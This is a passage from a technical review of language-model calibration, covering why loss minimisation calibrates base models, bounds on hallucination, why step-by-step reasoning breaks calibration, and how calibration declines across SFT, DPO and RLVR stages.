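The theorem holds for any collapsing function, whether it groups answers by meaning or by number of letters. Grouping by meaning can be special only if it makes the tilts easier for a model to learn than some other groupings do.

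Real models are only approximately calibrated, so the theorem is useful only if a version of it holds for small errors. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, had already proved one for yes-or-no predictions. They call the largest reduction in loss that any smooth adjustment of the predictions could achieve the post-processing gap. For log loss,

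$$2\,\mathrm{smCE}^2 \le \text{gap} \le 4\,\mathrm{smCE}$$

where smCE is a smooth calibration error, similar in purpose to the smECE but defined differently. If no smooth adjustment would gain more than 0.001 nats, this error is at most about 0.022. Nakkiran and colleagues extend the result to many classes and to other proper losses, the losses whose expected value is lowest when the stated probabilities are the true ones.

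The square in the inequality also means that small errors add very little to the loss. In the example, an overconfidence of ten percentage points added 0.023 nats per question, but a confidence of 0.70 with an accuracy of 0.68 adds only 0.0009. Removing errors of that size would barely reduce the loss, so the theory gives reason to expect calibration errors to be small but not zero.

### The assumption about pretraining

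The theorem does not by itself explain why base models are calibrated, because it leaves open why pretraining would make a model locally loss-optimal. Nakkiran and colleagues assume, without proof, that if a model could easily learn every tilt in a family, for instance by training a small set of added weights, then pretraining has already achieved whatever reduction in loss those tilts could provide. For semantic calibration, the tilts are easy to learn only if the model can predict its own answer before writing it.

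The assumption can't hold for every kind of model, since minimising log loss does not always produce calibration. Błasiok and colleagues show this with logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no label from a weighted sum of inputs. Their example has a single input, spread evenly between −3 and 1 for negative cases and between −1 and 3 for positive ones, and both kinds are equally common. Between −1 and 1, the two labels are therefore equally likely. Yet the logistic curve with the lowest loss rises through this range, and at an input of 0.9 it predicts a positive label with a probability of almost 0.8. A smooth adjustment of the predictions would lower the loss, but training can't reach it because the adjusted predictions would no longer follow a logistic curve.

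Trigram models, an older kind of language model that predicts each word from the two words before it, had a similar limit. Kalai and Vempala observe that these models are naturally calibrated on next words but mostly produce gibberish. A trigram model could not make the correction for overconfidence, because it depends on the whole question and the model has access to only two words.

Deep networks are more flexible. A few extra layers can compute a smooth adjustment of a network's output, and Błasiok and colleagues give three reasons to expect that good networks have no such adjustment left to make:

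- If adding a few layers would noticeably lower the loss, the people who built the network would probably have added them.
- Gradient descent, the usual training method, may find such adjustments by itself. Błasiok and colleagues call this idea informal and speculative.
- A network that minimises its loss plus a penalty for complexity is provably close to calibrated, if the family of networks includes every adjusted version of its members and an adjustment adds little to the penalty. For squared loss, if an adjustment raises the penalty by at most $\lambda$, the smooth calibration error is at most $\sqrt{\lambda}$.

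Only the last of these is a theorem, and it applies to a network with the lowest possible penalised loss, which practical training doesn't guarantee. *$L_2$-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) uses the same post-processing gap to bound calibration error under a common penalty on large parameters.

*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves a stronger theorem that needs no penalty. It concerns networks with the lowest squared loss for their size, and limits any pattern in their errors that a smaller network of $k$ nodes could detect. For all but at most $(k+2)/\alpha$ network sizes, the average strength of any such pattern is at most $\sqrt{\alpha}$. With $k = 100$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the limit is 0.1, and at most 10,200 sizes can exceed it.

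The proof is a counting argument. If a small network could detect a pattern in the large network's errors, attaching it to the large one would lower the loss by more than $\alpha$. The lowest achievable loss lies between 0 and 1 and never rises as networks get larger, so it can drop by that much at only a limited number of sizes. The result extends to log loss. It covers only yes-or-no labels and the best network of each size, so it doesn't guarantee anything about the network that gradient descent finds.

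*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) studies a case closer to language models, recurrent neural networks, which read text one token at a time and carry a memory forward. A test takes the start of a real document and the next $k$ tokens, either real or generated by the model, and outputs 0 or 1. If the test's average output differs between real and generated text, applying an exponential tilt based on the test to the model's probabilities lowers the loss. If a slightly larger network would barely lower the loss, no such test of limited size can distinguish the model's text from real text.

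A test of this kind could detect overconfidence. For example, if the model's confidence is 0.70 on a set of questions but its top answer is right on only 60 percent of them, a test that outputs 1 when the next tokens contain that answer would do so for 70 percent of generated answers and 60 percent of real ones. But the theorem covers only tests much smaller than the model, so it applies here only if a small network can estimate the large model's confidence. The theorem also assumes that training finds the lowest loss for each network size, and its bound on the resulting network's running time grows exponentially with the length of the window.

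Pretraining can miss an available reduction in loss, as it does on long text. Over several hundred tokens, the entropy of text from base models rises above their log loss on human text. Raising the probability of each complete text to a power slightly above 1, and then rescaling, would lower the loss. This is also an exponential tilt, with one parameter and $\mu(z)$ proportional to $\log p(z)$. But Cao and colleagues explain that it is intractable because the rescaling runs over all possible texts. The usual substitute, lowering the temperature at each token, raises the log loss. They prove that a token-by-token correction is possible in principle if another model can predict the entropy of the remaining text, but the procedure is impractical.

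An adjustment that is simple to describe can therefore remain unlearned after pretraining because it is hard to carry out one token at a time. This supports making ease of learning the condition, as Nakkiran and colleagues do, but it also makes the theory harder to apply, because one must first establish which adjustments are easy for a given model to learn.

### Why only the top class

The same equivalence holds for full calibration, which covers every class. The family of tilts is much larger, though, because each tilt can depend on the model's whole distribution over classes and can adjust every class separately. Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect base models to be fully calibrated. They argue that the assumption about pretraining fails here because the family is too large to learn from a realistic number of examples.

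If confidence is rounded to steps of 5 percent, a tilt for the top class needs at most 20 numbers, one for each level above zero. But a tilt for full calibration can have ten different numbers for each possible distribution over ten classes, and with the same rounding there are about ten million such distributions. Most of them would never occur in training, so the model could not learn how to correct them.

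Nakkiran and colleagues think the argument probably extends to some properties between these two. One candidate is top-label calibration, which requires confidence to match accuracy separately for each top-ranked answer.

### Familiar questions and several question sets

The equivalence relates loss and calibration on the same distribution of questions and answers. But pretraining lowers the loss on pretraining text, while the calibration tests use TriviaQA, GSM8K and other question sets. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore assume that pretraining text is so large and varied that a model behaves as if it had trained on the test questions too. This is plausible only if similar questions, in a similar format, make up a reasonable share of the text. If they are very rare, a large error on them barely affects the total loss, so pretraining is unlikely to correct it.

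A low overall loss also does not guarantee calibration on each part of the text, because errors on different subjects can cancel. Suppose a model answers equal numbers of arithmetic and trivia questions, all with a confidence of 0.70, and is right on 80 percent of the arithmetic and 60 percent of the trivia. No tilt that depends only on confidence would lower the loss, but one that also depends on the subject would. Raising the confidence to 0.80 on arithmetic and lowering it to 0.60 on trivia would reduce the loss by an average of about 0.024 nats per question.

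The equivalence theorem also has a version for multicalibration, which is calibration within many groups at once. A model is calibrated on each of two question sets if and only if no tilt that depends on both its confidence and the question set would lower its loss on the mixture. Pretraining should achieve this if the model can easily tell the two sets apart. Nakkiran and colleagues consider this condition met in their experiments because arithmetic problems look very different from trivia questions.

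The same reasoning doesn't guarantee calibration on groups of questions that are hard to recognise. Trick questions, for example, resemble ordinary ones. A model that can't tell them apart can't lower its confidence on the trick questions alone, so it can be overconfident on them even if it is well calibrated on trick and ordinary questions taken together.

### Why many image classifiers are miscalibrated

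Image classifiers usually train on log loss too, yet some are severely overconfident. Błasiok et al. and Nakkiran et al. both explain this by the difference between training loss and loss on new examples. Calibration on new examples requires the loss on those examples to be locally optimal, and training lowers that loss only as long as it moves together with the training loss.

They can separate when a large network trains for a long time on a small set of images. Consider a classifier with two classes that is already right on every training image and on 90 percent of new ones. Raising its confidence from 0.90 to 0.99 on every image changes the losses as follows:

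| | Confidence 0.90 | Confidence 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on training images (nats) | 0.105 | 0.010 |
| Loss on new images (nats) | 0.325 | 0.470 |
| Accuracy on new images | 90% | 90% |

The training loss falls by nine tenths, so training continues in this direction. The classifier becomes overconfident on new images but makes no additional mistakes. According to Nakkiran and colleagues, developers of image classifiers care mainly about the error rate and often keep training while the loss on new images rises. Developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop before it rises.

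The amount of training data also affects calibration. Many language models train on most of their text only once, so each batch is new to them, and lowering the training loss also lowers the loss on new text. Błasiok and colleagues use training set size to explain why newer image classifiers, which train on far more data, are often well calibrated.

This account fits the known pattern, but it is an after-the-fact explanation, not the result of a controlled experiment. Researchers could test it by training a language model for many rounds on a small body of text, past the point where the loss on new text starts to rise. If the account is right, the model should become overconfident about meanings as well.

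### Why calibrated models still give false answers

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use a closely related argument to explain hallucinations, which they define as plausible falsehoods. They divide the plausible texts into a set $\mathcal{V}$ of valid ones and a set $\mathcal{E}$ of errors, and assume that the training text contains no errors. Their measure of miscalibration uses a single threshold. Let $A$ be the set of all texts to which the model gives a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Then

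$$\delta = \bigl|\hat p(A) - p(A)\bigr|$$

where $\hat p(A)$ is the share of the model's own output that falls in $A$ and $p(A)$ is the share of the training text that does. If 38 percent of the generated texts and 30 percent of the real ones are above the threshold, $\delta$ is 0.08.

Minimising the loss makes $\delta$ small for the same reason it produces semantic calibration. If we multiply the probability of every text in $A$ by a factor $s$ and rescale, the slope of the loss at $s = 1$ has exactly the size $\delta$. So if $\delta$ is not 0, a factor slightly above or below 1 lowers the loss. A small $\delta$ is easier to learn than semantic calibration, because the model has to learn only one factor instead of one for every level of confidence. It is also a weaker property, because a model that gives every plausible text the same probability has a $\delta$ of 0, although it has learned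 nothing about which of them are true.

Even this weak calibration forces a base model to make errors. Kalai and colleagues compare generating text with the task of classifying texts as valid or not, where half of the examples come from the training distribution and half are random errors. The classifier accepts a text if the model's probability for it is above the threshold. If $\mathrm{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is false and $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of texts this classifier gets wrong, then

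$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

The classifier can make two kinds of mistakes, and both lead the model to generate errors. If it accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ and will sometimes generate it. If it rejects valid texts, part of the real text lies below this threshold. A calibrated model then generates about the same share of its output from below the threshold, where nearly all texts are errors if errors greatly outnumber valid texts.

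Birthdays are a good example because no pattern connects a person to a date. For facts like these, the bound depends on the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact occurs exactly once. A classic estimate by Alan Turing uses this share to predict how often future examples will contain a fact not seen in training. Kalai and Vempala connected this estimate to hallucinations, and Kalai and colleagues extended their result to questions and answers such as "I don't know". If there are 100 million training examples, 364 wrong dates for each person and a singleton rate of 20 percent, a base model is wrong on at least about 18 percent of such questions, minus $\delta$.

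A model can make these errors and still be semantically calibrated. A model that has never seen a person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates has about 0.3 percent confidence in its top answer and is right about that often. It is perfectly calibrated, even though nearly every date it generates is false. It could avoid the errors by always replying "I don't know", but its loss would be higher because the training text seldom continues that way.

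Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and reply "I don't know" to all others. It would make no errors, but their inequality implies that it would be badly calibrated wherever valid and false texts are hard to tell apart. Kalai and Vempala also see no statistical reason for a model to get facts wrong when they occur many times in the training text, or to make mistakes in arithmetic, where it can learn the rule.

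Kalai and Vempala's own definition of calibration is closer to the semantic one because it applies to facts rather than strings. Among the facts that a model generates with probability $z$, the average frequency in the training distribution must also be $z$. This definition still measures calibration against how often writers mention a fact. Kalai and Vempala too assume that the text contains no errors, so in their setting a model that matches the text distribution is also truthful.

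### Matching the text and matching the truth

The main weakness of this explanation is that the answers in real text are sometimes wrong. In the equivalence theorem, the reference answer is whatever answer the text contains. A low loss can therefore calibrate a model to what people write, but tests of calibration score its answers against the truth.

At any level of confidence, the share of questions on which the top answer agrees with the text differs from the share on which it is true by at most the share on which the text is wrong. If 2 percent of the written answers are wrong, a model that is perfectly calibrated to the text is miscalibrated to the truth by at most 2 percentage points. If 20 percent are wrong, the error can be as large as 20 points.

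Shared misconceptions in the training text make the model overconfident, while scattered mistakes make it underconfident. Suppose that 5 percent of the answers in the text are wrong, that these mistakes are spread evenly over all questions, and that they almost never match the model's top answer. When the model's confidence is 0.70, its top answer agrees with the text 70 percent of the time but is true about 74 percent of the time.

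An error of that size would be visible next to the errors of 0.02 to 0.03 that Nakkiran and colleagues measured for the Qwen3 base models. Those errors may be low because the relevant text is more accurate than the web as a whole. The prompts in these experiments begin with five questions and their correct answers, and text that continues such a list may come largely from quizzes and textbooks. Another possible reason is that errors in opposite directions partly cancel. One such error is the upward bias from using the same samples to choose the top class and measure its frequency. The measurements don't distinguish between these explanations.

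Kalai and colleagues list false statements in the training text as another source of errors, under the heading "garbage in, garbage out", but do not formally analyze their effect. Better training on the same text would not remove these errors, because a model with the lowest possible loss would reproduce the distribution of the text exactly and give each misconception the same probability as it has in the text.

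## Why step-by-step reasoning breaks calibration in base models

Pretraining should calibrate a model only if the model can easily learn the tilts that would correct its confidence. A tilt changes the probabilities of whole answers, such as all strings that mean "Paris", but a model can only adjust the probabilities of one token at a time. To make "Paris" less likely, it has to lower the probabilities of the first tokens that tend to lead to that answer. The model must therefore estimate how each possible first token affects the final meaning before it has generated the answer.

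### Adjusting an answer one token at a time

Nakkiran and colleagues call these estimates intermediate confidences. Let $k^*$ be the most probable class given only the question $x$. Once the model has written the first $i$ tokens of an answer $z$, the intermediate confidence is the probability that the finished answer will fall in that class:

$$g_i(z_{\le i}; x) = \Pr\bigl(B_x(z) = k^* \mid x, z_{\le i}\bigr)$$

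Before the first token, this probability equals the semantic confidence $C(x)$. It rises or falls with each token and ends at 1 or 0 when the answer is complete. The class $k^*$ stays the same even if another class becomes more likely along the way.

With these numbers, the tilt becomes a simple rule for the next token. Its new probability is proportional to

$$p(z_i \mid x, z_{<i}) \, \bigl[\,1 + (e^{\tau(C(x))} - 1)\; g_i(z_{\le i}; x)\,\bigr]$$

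Take a model that has a confidence of 0.70 but should have 0.60, so that $e^{\tau}$ is 0.643. Suppose it can begin its answer in three ways:

| First token | Old probability | Chance of ending in "Paris" | Factor | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.400 | 1.0 | 0.643 | 0.343 |
| "It" | 0.500 | 0.6 | 0.786 | 0.524 |
| "Rome" | 0.100 | 0 | 1 | 0.133 |

If the answer starts with "It", the same rule lowers the chance that it continues to "Paris" from 0.60 to 0.49. The total probability of "Paris" is then 0.60, as intended.

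Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can apply any tilt in this family. Its inputs are the original next-token probabilities, the confidence at the start and the current intermediate confidences, and its depth does not grow with the length of the answer. A model that can compute its intermediate confidences therefore needs only a small addition to compute the corrected probabilities. The theorem shows that a network can represent this circuit, but it is still a conjecture that training would find it.

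The model has to predict its own answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Suppose it names Sydney as the capital of Australia in 70 percent of its samples. To apply the tilt, it must be able to predict that it will say this 70 percent of the time, but it needs no information about the correct answer, Canberra. The theory can therefore predict whether a model will be calibrated on a set of questions without using the correct answers.

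### Testing whether a model can predict its own answers

To make this condition testable, Nakkiran and colleagues simplify it. In their version, a base model should be semantically calibrated if it can easily learn to output the distribution of its own answers immediately after the question. This tests prediction only at the start of the response, not at every later token, but prediction is probably hardest there. It also requires the whole distribution over classes, which is more than the tilt requires.

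They tested the condition on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, with five Qwen2.5 base models of 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Each model answered in three styles (a number, a full sentence, or reasoning followed by an answer), which gave 15 configurations. For each question, they sampled 50 responses from the base model and reduced each to its final answer. They then trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the original model, to give those answers straight after the question. In the reasoning style, the 50 answers come from complete chains of thought, but the adapter has to produce them without reasoning.

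The adapter's score on 2,000 held-out questions is the KL gap (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence), which measures how far its distribution is from the base model's:

$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log p_\phi(B_x(z) \mid x)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[H(x)\bigr]$$

Here $p_\phi$ is the adapter's distribution, $z$ is a response sampled from the base model and $H(x)$ is the base model's semantic entropy. The first term is the adapter's log loss in predicting the base model's answers. The second is the lowest loss any predictor could achieve, so a perfect adapter has a gap of 0. If the base model splits its answers 0.7 to 0.3 and the adapter gives each a probability of 0.5, the gap is 0.08 nats. If the base model always answers 42 after reasoning but the adapter gives 42 a probability of 0.1, the gap is 2.3 nats.

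Configurations with a small gap also had a small calibration error. Both were large in the reasoning configurations and in one other, the 0.5-billion-parameter model answering in full sentences. That configuration is an exception to the finding that base models are calibrated when they answer directly, but it fits the theory because the adapter also failed to predict the model's answers.

The 15 points are weaker evidence than 15 independent points would be, because they share one model family and one set of questions. Most of the correlation comes from the contrast between reasoning and direct answers. Responses with reasoning are also longer and more often correct, so length or accuracy would correlate with calibration error in much the same way. The small model's sentences are the only case that separates the gap from the presence of reasoning, and a single case could have some other cause.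 The experiment is good evidence that the theory's condition fails when models reason, but not that this failure causes the miscalibration.

A stronger test would use other model families and vary the number of steps a problem needs, so that the gap changes gradually within one answer style. Researchers could also measure the intermediate confidences directly. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) describes a suitable method, which stops a text at each token, samples many continuations and records how they end. The distribution of outcomes can change abruptly at a single token. Training an adapter to predict these distributions would test the condition throughout the answer, not only at the start.

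### Reasoning before the answer

When a model answers a word problem directly, its answer depends only on computation it can do before the first token. It may spread its probability over several guesses, but an adapter can learn that spread. With a chain of thought, the answer depends on intermediate results that the model has not yet written. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that the extra computation that makes reasoning useful also breaks their explanation of calibration. If a model could predict the outcome of its reasoning from the question alone, the reasoning would be of little use.

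Probes of models' internal states give some independent support. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to read the final answer from a model's internal state at each point of its reasoning. One task was to determine whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on such tasks, the probe gave the final answer a probability of about 0.5, no better than guessing, until the model had counted the last digit. The probability then jumped to 0.97. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model showed the same pattern.

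On questions about knowledge and common sense, the probes could often detect the answer early. But on almost all tasks, these early readings were less accurate than the answers the model gave without reasoning. Xu and colleagues interpret them as a rough impression of the answer rather than a completed plan.

Both models had been through post-training, so the evidence about base models is indirect. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) also cautions that a probe can read an answer the model may not have settled on. A probe can also miss information that is present in another form.

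A model's answer is sometimes determined before its reasoning ends. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses probes to look for yes-or-no answers that are present before the first step of reasoning. If a base model can predict its answer in such cases, the theory does not predict that the reasoning will harm calibration.

Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models that were well calibrated when answering mathematics questions directly became underconfident when they reasoned first, so mathematics alone can't be the cause of the miscalibration. The theory predicts that calibration may fail, but not in which direction. Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning are a separate case because they are no longer trained to minimize log loss.

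Earlier studies disagree about whether reasoning harms calibration. Zhang (2024), in *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, found that chain-of-thought prompts can cause miscalibration. Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, found that intermediate explanations improve calibration when confidence comes from the agreement between samples. They compared several measures of agreement, so they may have measured something other than class mass. Still, their result suggests that reasoning may not harm calibration on every kind of question.

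### Slips and doubt in the same number

On GSM8K, the most common answer after reasoning is almost always right, but it is often only a weak plurality of the sampled answers. If that answer makes up 60 percent of the samples on every question and is correct on 98 percent of the questions, the model is underconfident by 0.38.

The confidence is low because it is an average over many ways of reasoning. If $r$ is a chain of thought and $a$ is the final answer that follows it, the mass of a class is

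$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_r p(r \mid x) \sum_{a \,\in\, k} p(a \mid x, r)$$

By the end of a chain, the written steps usually leave little choice about the answer, so the inner sum is close to 0 or 1. The class mass is then roughly the share of chains that arrive at that answer. Chains can miss it for two quite different reasons:

- The model may make random slips. If a problem takes eight steps and each goes wrong 6 percent of the time, only 61 percent of the chains are free of errors. The faulty chains end in many different numbers, so the right answer still wins easily.
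- The model may be in doubt about the problem itself. Suppose that 60 percent of its chains read an ambiguous question one way and 40 percent read it another way, with no slips in either. The most common answer is then right only if the more common reading is.

The confidence is about 0.60 in both cases, which is calibrated only if the most common answer is right on about 60 percent of questions. That might be true when the model is in doubt, but when the disagreement comes from slips, the most common answer is right on nearly every question. Class mass after reasoning therefore depends on both how reliably the model carries out steps and how uncertain it is about the answer. The underconfidence on GSM8K suggests that slips cause much of the disagreement there.

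To correct this, the model would have to favour the steps that lead to its most common answer. Where it might write either "48/2" or "48×2", it would need to estimate how often the reasoning after each would end in that answer. In effect, it would have to predict its most common answer before writing the solution.

### Majority voting and other explanations

Voting over chains of thought is a standard way to raise accuracy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, solved 56.5 percent of GSM8K problems with a single chain and 74.4 percent with a vote over 40. The underconfidence might then come from the scoring method, which measures the accuracy of the vote but bases confidence on how often single samples agree.

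Nakkiran and colleagues scored direct answers by the same vote and found them calibrated, so voting alone can't explain why step-by-step reasoning breaks calibration. Voting raises accuracy a lot only when errors are spread across different answers, as random slips are. It doesn't help when samples share the same mistake. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) examines this pattern by comparing the same model with and without a reasoning chain.

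Scoring single samples instead would not settle the question. The correct class never has more mass than the top class, so single-sample accuracy cannot exceed semantic confidence, and no model could appear underconfident. Calibrated direct answers would also look overconfident. For example, if the top class has a mass of 0.60 and is correct on 60 percent of questions, single samples are right at most 52 percent of the time.

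How accuracy is measured also matters in practice. For one model on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.21 between agreement and the correctness of the majority answer. The correlation between agreement and single-sample accuracy was 0.12, which could be due to chance.

Log loss is a better check. In the example with 0.60 confidence and 0.98 accuracy, raising the top class's probability to 0.98 would lower the loss by 0.42 nats per question. The model is therefore underconfident even by its own training objective, not just because answers are scored by vote. The two explanations are compatible, since voting explains the high accuracy, and the difficulty of predicting the answer may explain why pretraining did not raise the confidence to match. Over a 100-token solution, the gain is only about 0.004 nats per token, which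 may also have been too small for training to capture.

A more serious rival to the theory is that errors accumulate in long text. Cao and colleagues found that text sampled from base models becomes less predictable as it gets longer. In a chain of thought, one unlikely token, such as a wrong digit, can make all the later steps wrong. This would produce scattered wrong answers and underconfidence. The effect depends on the length of the text, regardless of whether the model can predict its answer.

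Three experiments could help to separate these explanations:

- Researchers could ask base models for a paragraph of background before the answer to a trivia question. If length is the problem, the models should become underconfident. If the theory is right, they should stay calibrated wherever an adapter can predict the answer from the question.
- They could group the same mathematics samples in two ways, by whether the answer is above 100 and by whether it is odd or even. The texts and the voting rule would be identical, but a model can often guess the rough size of an answer before working it out, and seldom whether it is odd. The theory predicts better calibration for size.
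- They could train an adapter to imitate the tilted model, which reaches its most common answer more often. If a small adapter learned this easily and lowered the loss on new questions, pretraining would have missed an easy improvement, which the theory assumes does not happen.

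## How calibration changes at each stage of post-training

Comparing a finished assistant model with its base model shows the combined effect of all post-training stages. To trace a change in calibration to one stage, researchers need checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from before and after that stage, which few developers publish.

### Two early observations

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues briefly examined models that Anthropic had tuned by RLHF to be helpful and harmless. Their probabilities looked miscalibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 made them fairly well calibrated on several tests. At that setting, a 0.95 to 0.05 split between two options becomes 0.76 to 0.24. Changing the temperature can't alter the order of the options, so RLHF seems mainly to have exaggerated the differences between them.

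The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Two plots show GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. Confidence is the probability the model assigns to each answer letter. Calibration error rose from 0.007 to 0.074. The plots cover all of GPT-4's post-training at once, so they don't show which stage increased the error.

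Developers have rarely published such results since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the reports on nine later models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. Evidence about individual stages therefore comes from models with public weights.

### Finished instruct models

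Nakkiran and colleagues tested post-trained ("instruct") models on the same four question sets as the base models. Many were miscalibrated, and most of these were overconfident. Underconfidence occurred only in mathematics, for example when instruct models reasoned step by step on GSM8K, and no group of models was underconfident on TriviaQA or SimpleQA.

The results for three Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct-2 show that the effect of post-training depends on the style of answer (errors are smECE):

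| Model | Sentence, base | Sentence, instruct | Reasoning, base | Reasoning, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.017 | 0.490 | 0.230 | 0.099 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.031 | 0.507 | 0.203 | 0.126 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.024 | 0.504 | 0.202 | 0.154 |

Calibration error rose from a few hundredths to about 0.5 for answers given in a sentence, but fell for answers given after reasoning. Base models that reason first are underconfident on these problems, while instruct models are generally overconfident. Post-training therefore seems to have raised confidence in both styles. In the reasoning style, the increase first corrected the underconfidence and then made the models overconfident.

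With one-word answers, the same instruct models had calibration errors between 0.94 and 0.96. Overconfidence that large requires accuracy of 6 percent or less, so these models may also have failed to follow the answer format. The prompts also differed, since instruct models received explicit format instructions in addition to the five examples.

### Three checkpoints of one Mistral model

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three models from one lineage: the base model Mistral-7B-v0.1, a version after instruction tuning (zephyr-7b-sft-full), and a version after both instruction tuning and DPO (zephyr-7b-dpo-full).

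The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and instruction-tuned models were better calibrated. This fits the theory, since pretraining and instruction tuning both minimise log loss, which is a proper loss. DPO's loss is not proper, so the theory gives no reason to expect DPO to preserve calibration.

The comparison is more informative than one between a base model and a fully post-trained model, because the DPO model started from the instruction-tuned one. But it covers only one model lineage, with one instruction dataset and one preference dataset.

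### Every stage of OLMo 2

OLMo 2 is a fully open model family with public checkpoints after instruction tuning, DPO and RLVR. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested these checkpoints on TriviaQA with free-form answers. Calibration was worse than in the base model after each of these three stages. For the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, they compared only the base and finished models, and the finished models were also worse calibrated.

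Their confidence measure is average token probability, which depends on how an answer is worded. For example, a base model might answer with the single token "Paris", at a probability of 0.50. A tuned model might put the same token, also at 0.50, at the end of a sentence whose five other tokens each have a probability of 0.99. Its average would be 0.91, even though its probability for "Paris" is no higher. If instruction tuning teaches a model to answer in predictable full sentences, this measure can show overconfidence that comes only from the style.

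Style probably doesn't fully explain the loss of calibration. On TriviaQA, the final OLMo 2 model's calibration error was 0.212 using its own token probabilities, but 0.027 using the base model's probabilities for the same answers. Answer length can't explain this gap, although unfamiliar phrasing may have lowered the base model's probabilities.

### Sampling from a stated distribution

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, used a task that needs no factual knowledge. The prompt states a distribution, for example A with probability 0.7 and B with 0.3, and asks for one draw from it. They repeated each request 200 times at temperature 1 and measured the total-variation distance between the stated distribution $P$ and the observed frequencies $Q$:

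$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

A model that always replies "A" in this example has a distance of 0.3. The full test averages the distance over five distributions, two with two options and three with five. Even a perfect sampler would score about 0.04, because 200 draws rarely match the target exactly. A model that always gave one of the most probable options would score 0.54.

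For the OLMo 2 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters, the distance grew at every stage:

| Checkpoint | Mean distance from target | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.236 | |
| After SFT | 0.321 | 0.085 |
| After DPO | 0.411 | 0.090 |
| After RLVR | 0.442 | 0.031 |

Instruction tuning worsened calibration about as much as DPO did. The further decline in calibration after RLVR is small enough to be partly due to chance, but the stages came in the same order in a second run with a different random seed. The base model was already far from a perfect sampler, so post-training made an existing weakness worse. Because each stage started from the previous stage's model, these results show how much calibration declined at each stage, but not what DPO or RLVR would do if applied directly to a base model.

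More training alone does not have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder, which continues the pretraining of a Qwen2.5 base model on trillions more non-instruction tokens, had a distance of 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203. The instruct version of the same base model scored 0.540, exactly what a model would score by always giving a most probable option.

Jang and colleagues also varied the size of the tuning update. They subtracted the weights of the base model from those of the tuned model, multiplied the difference by a factor $\alpha$ and added the result back to the base weights:

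$$\theta_\alpha = \theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the base model, $\alpha = 1$ gives the tuned model, and $\alpha = 1.25$ moves the weights past the tuned model in the same direction. The prompt stayed the same, so only the weights changed.

| $\alpha$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, base to SFT | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
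| Qwen2.5, base to instruct | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

The distance rose with $\alpha$ in both lineages, although it was flat at first for OLMo 2. Between $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$, the probability of the model's most likely option also rose, from 0.40 to 0.48 for OLMo 2 and from 0.59 to 0.85 for Qwen2.5.

This task tests whether a model can sample from a distribution stated in the prompt, so there is no fact for the model to be unsure of. Tuned models that fail at it can still describe the distribution accurately when asked. On a trivia question, by contrast, a model spreads its answers because it is uncertain of the fact. A model might be unable to imitate a coin toss and still spread its answers appropriately when it doesn't know a fact. The results therefore support the view that each stage concentrates a model's output, but they don't measure semantic calibration.

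### The disagreement about instruction tuning

In theory, calibration can survive instruction tuning. Results from the Mistral lineage mostly fit this, but those from OLMo 2 and from two experiments in which researchers did the tuning themselves do not.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, tuned the original LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters on two collections of instructions. They tested it on predicting the next token of ordinary text, on naming entities in Wikipedia sentences, and on MMLU. Huang and colleagues, whose results for base models in many languages appeared earlier, also tuned those models and tested them again. The studies that isolate instruction tuning differ in what they measure:

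| Study | Base model | Quantity measured | Effect of instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakkiran and colleagues | Mistral 7B | Class mass | Still better calibrated than after DPO |
| Tan and colleagues | OLMo 2 | Average token probability | Worse |
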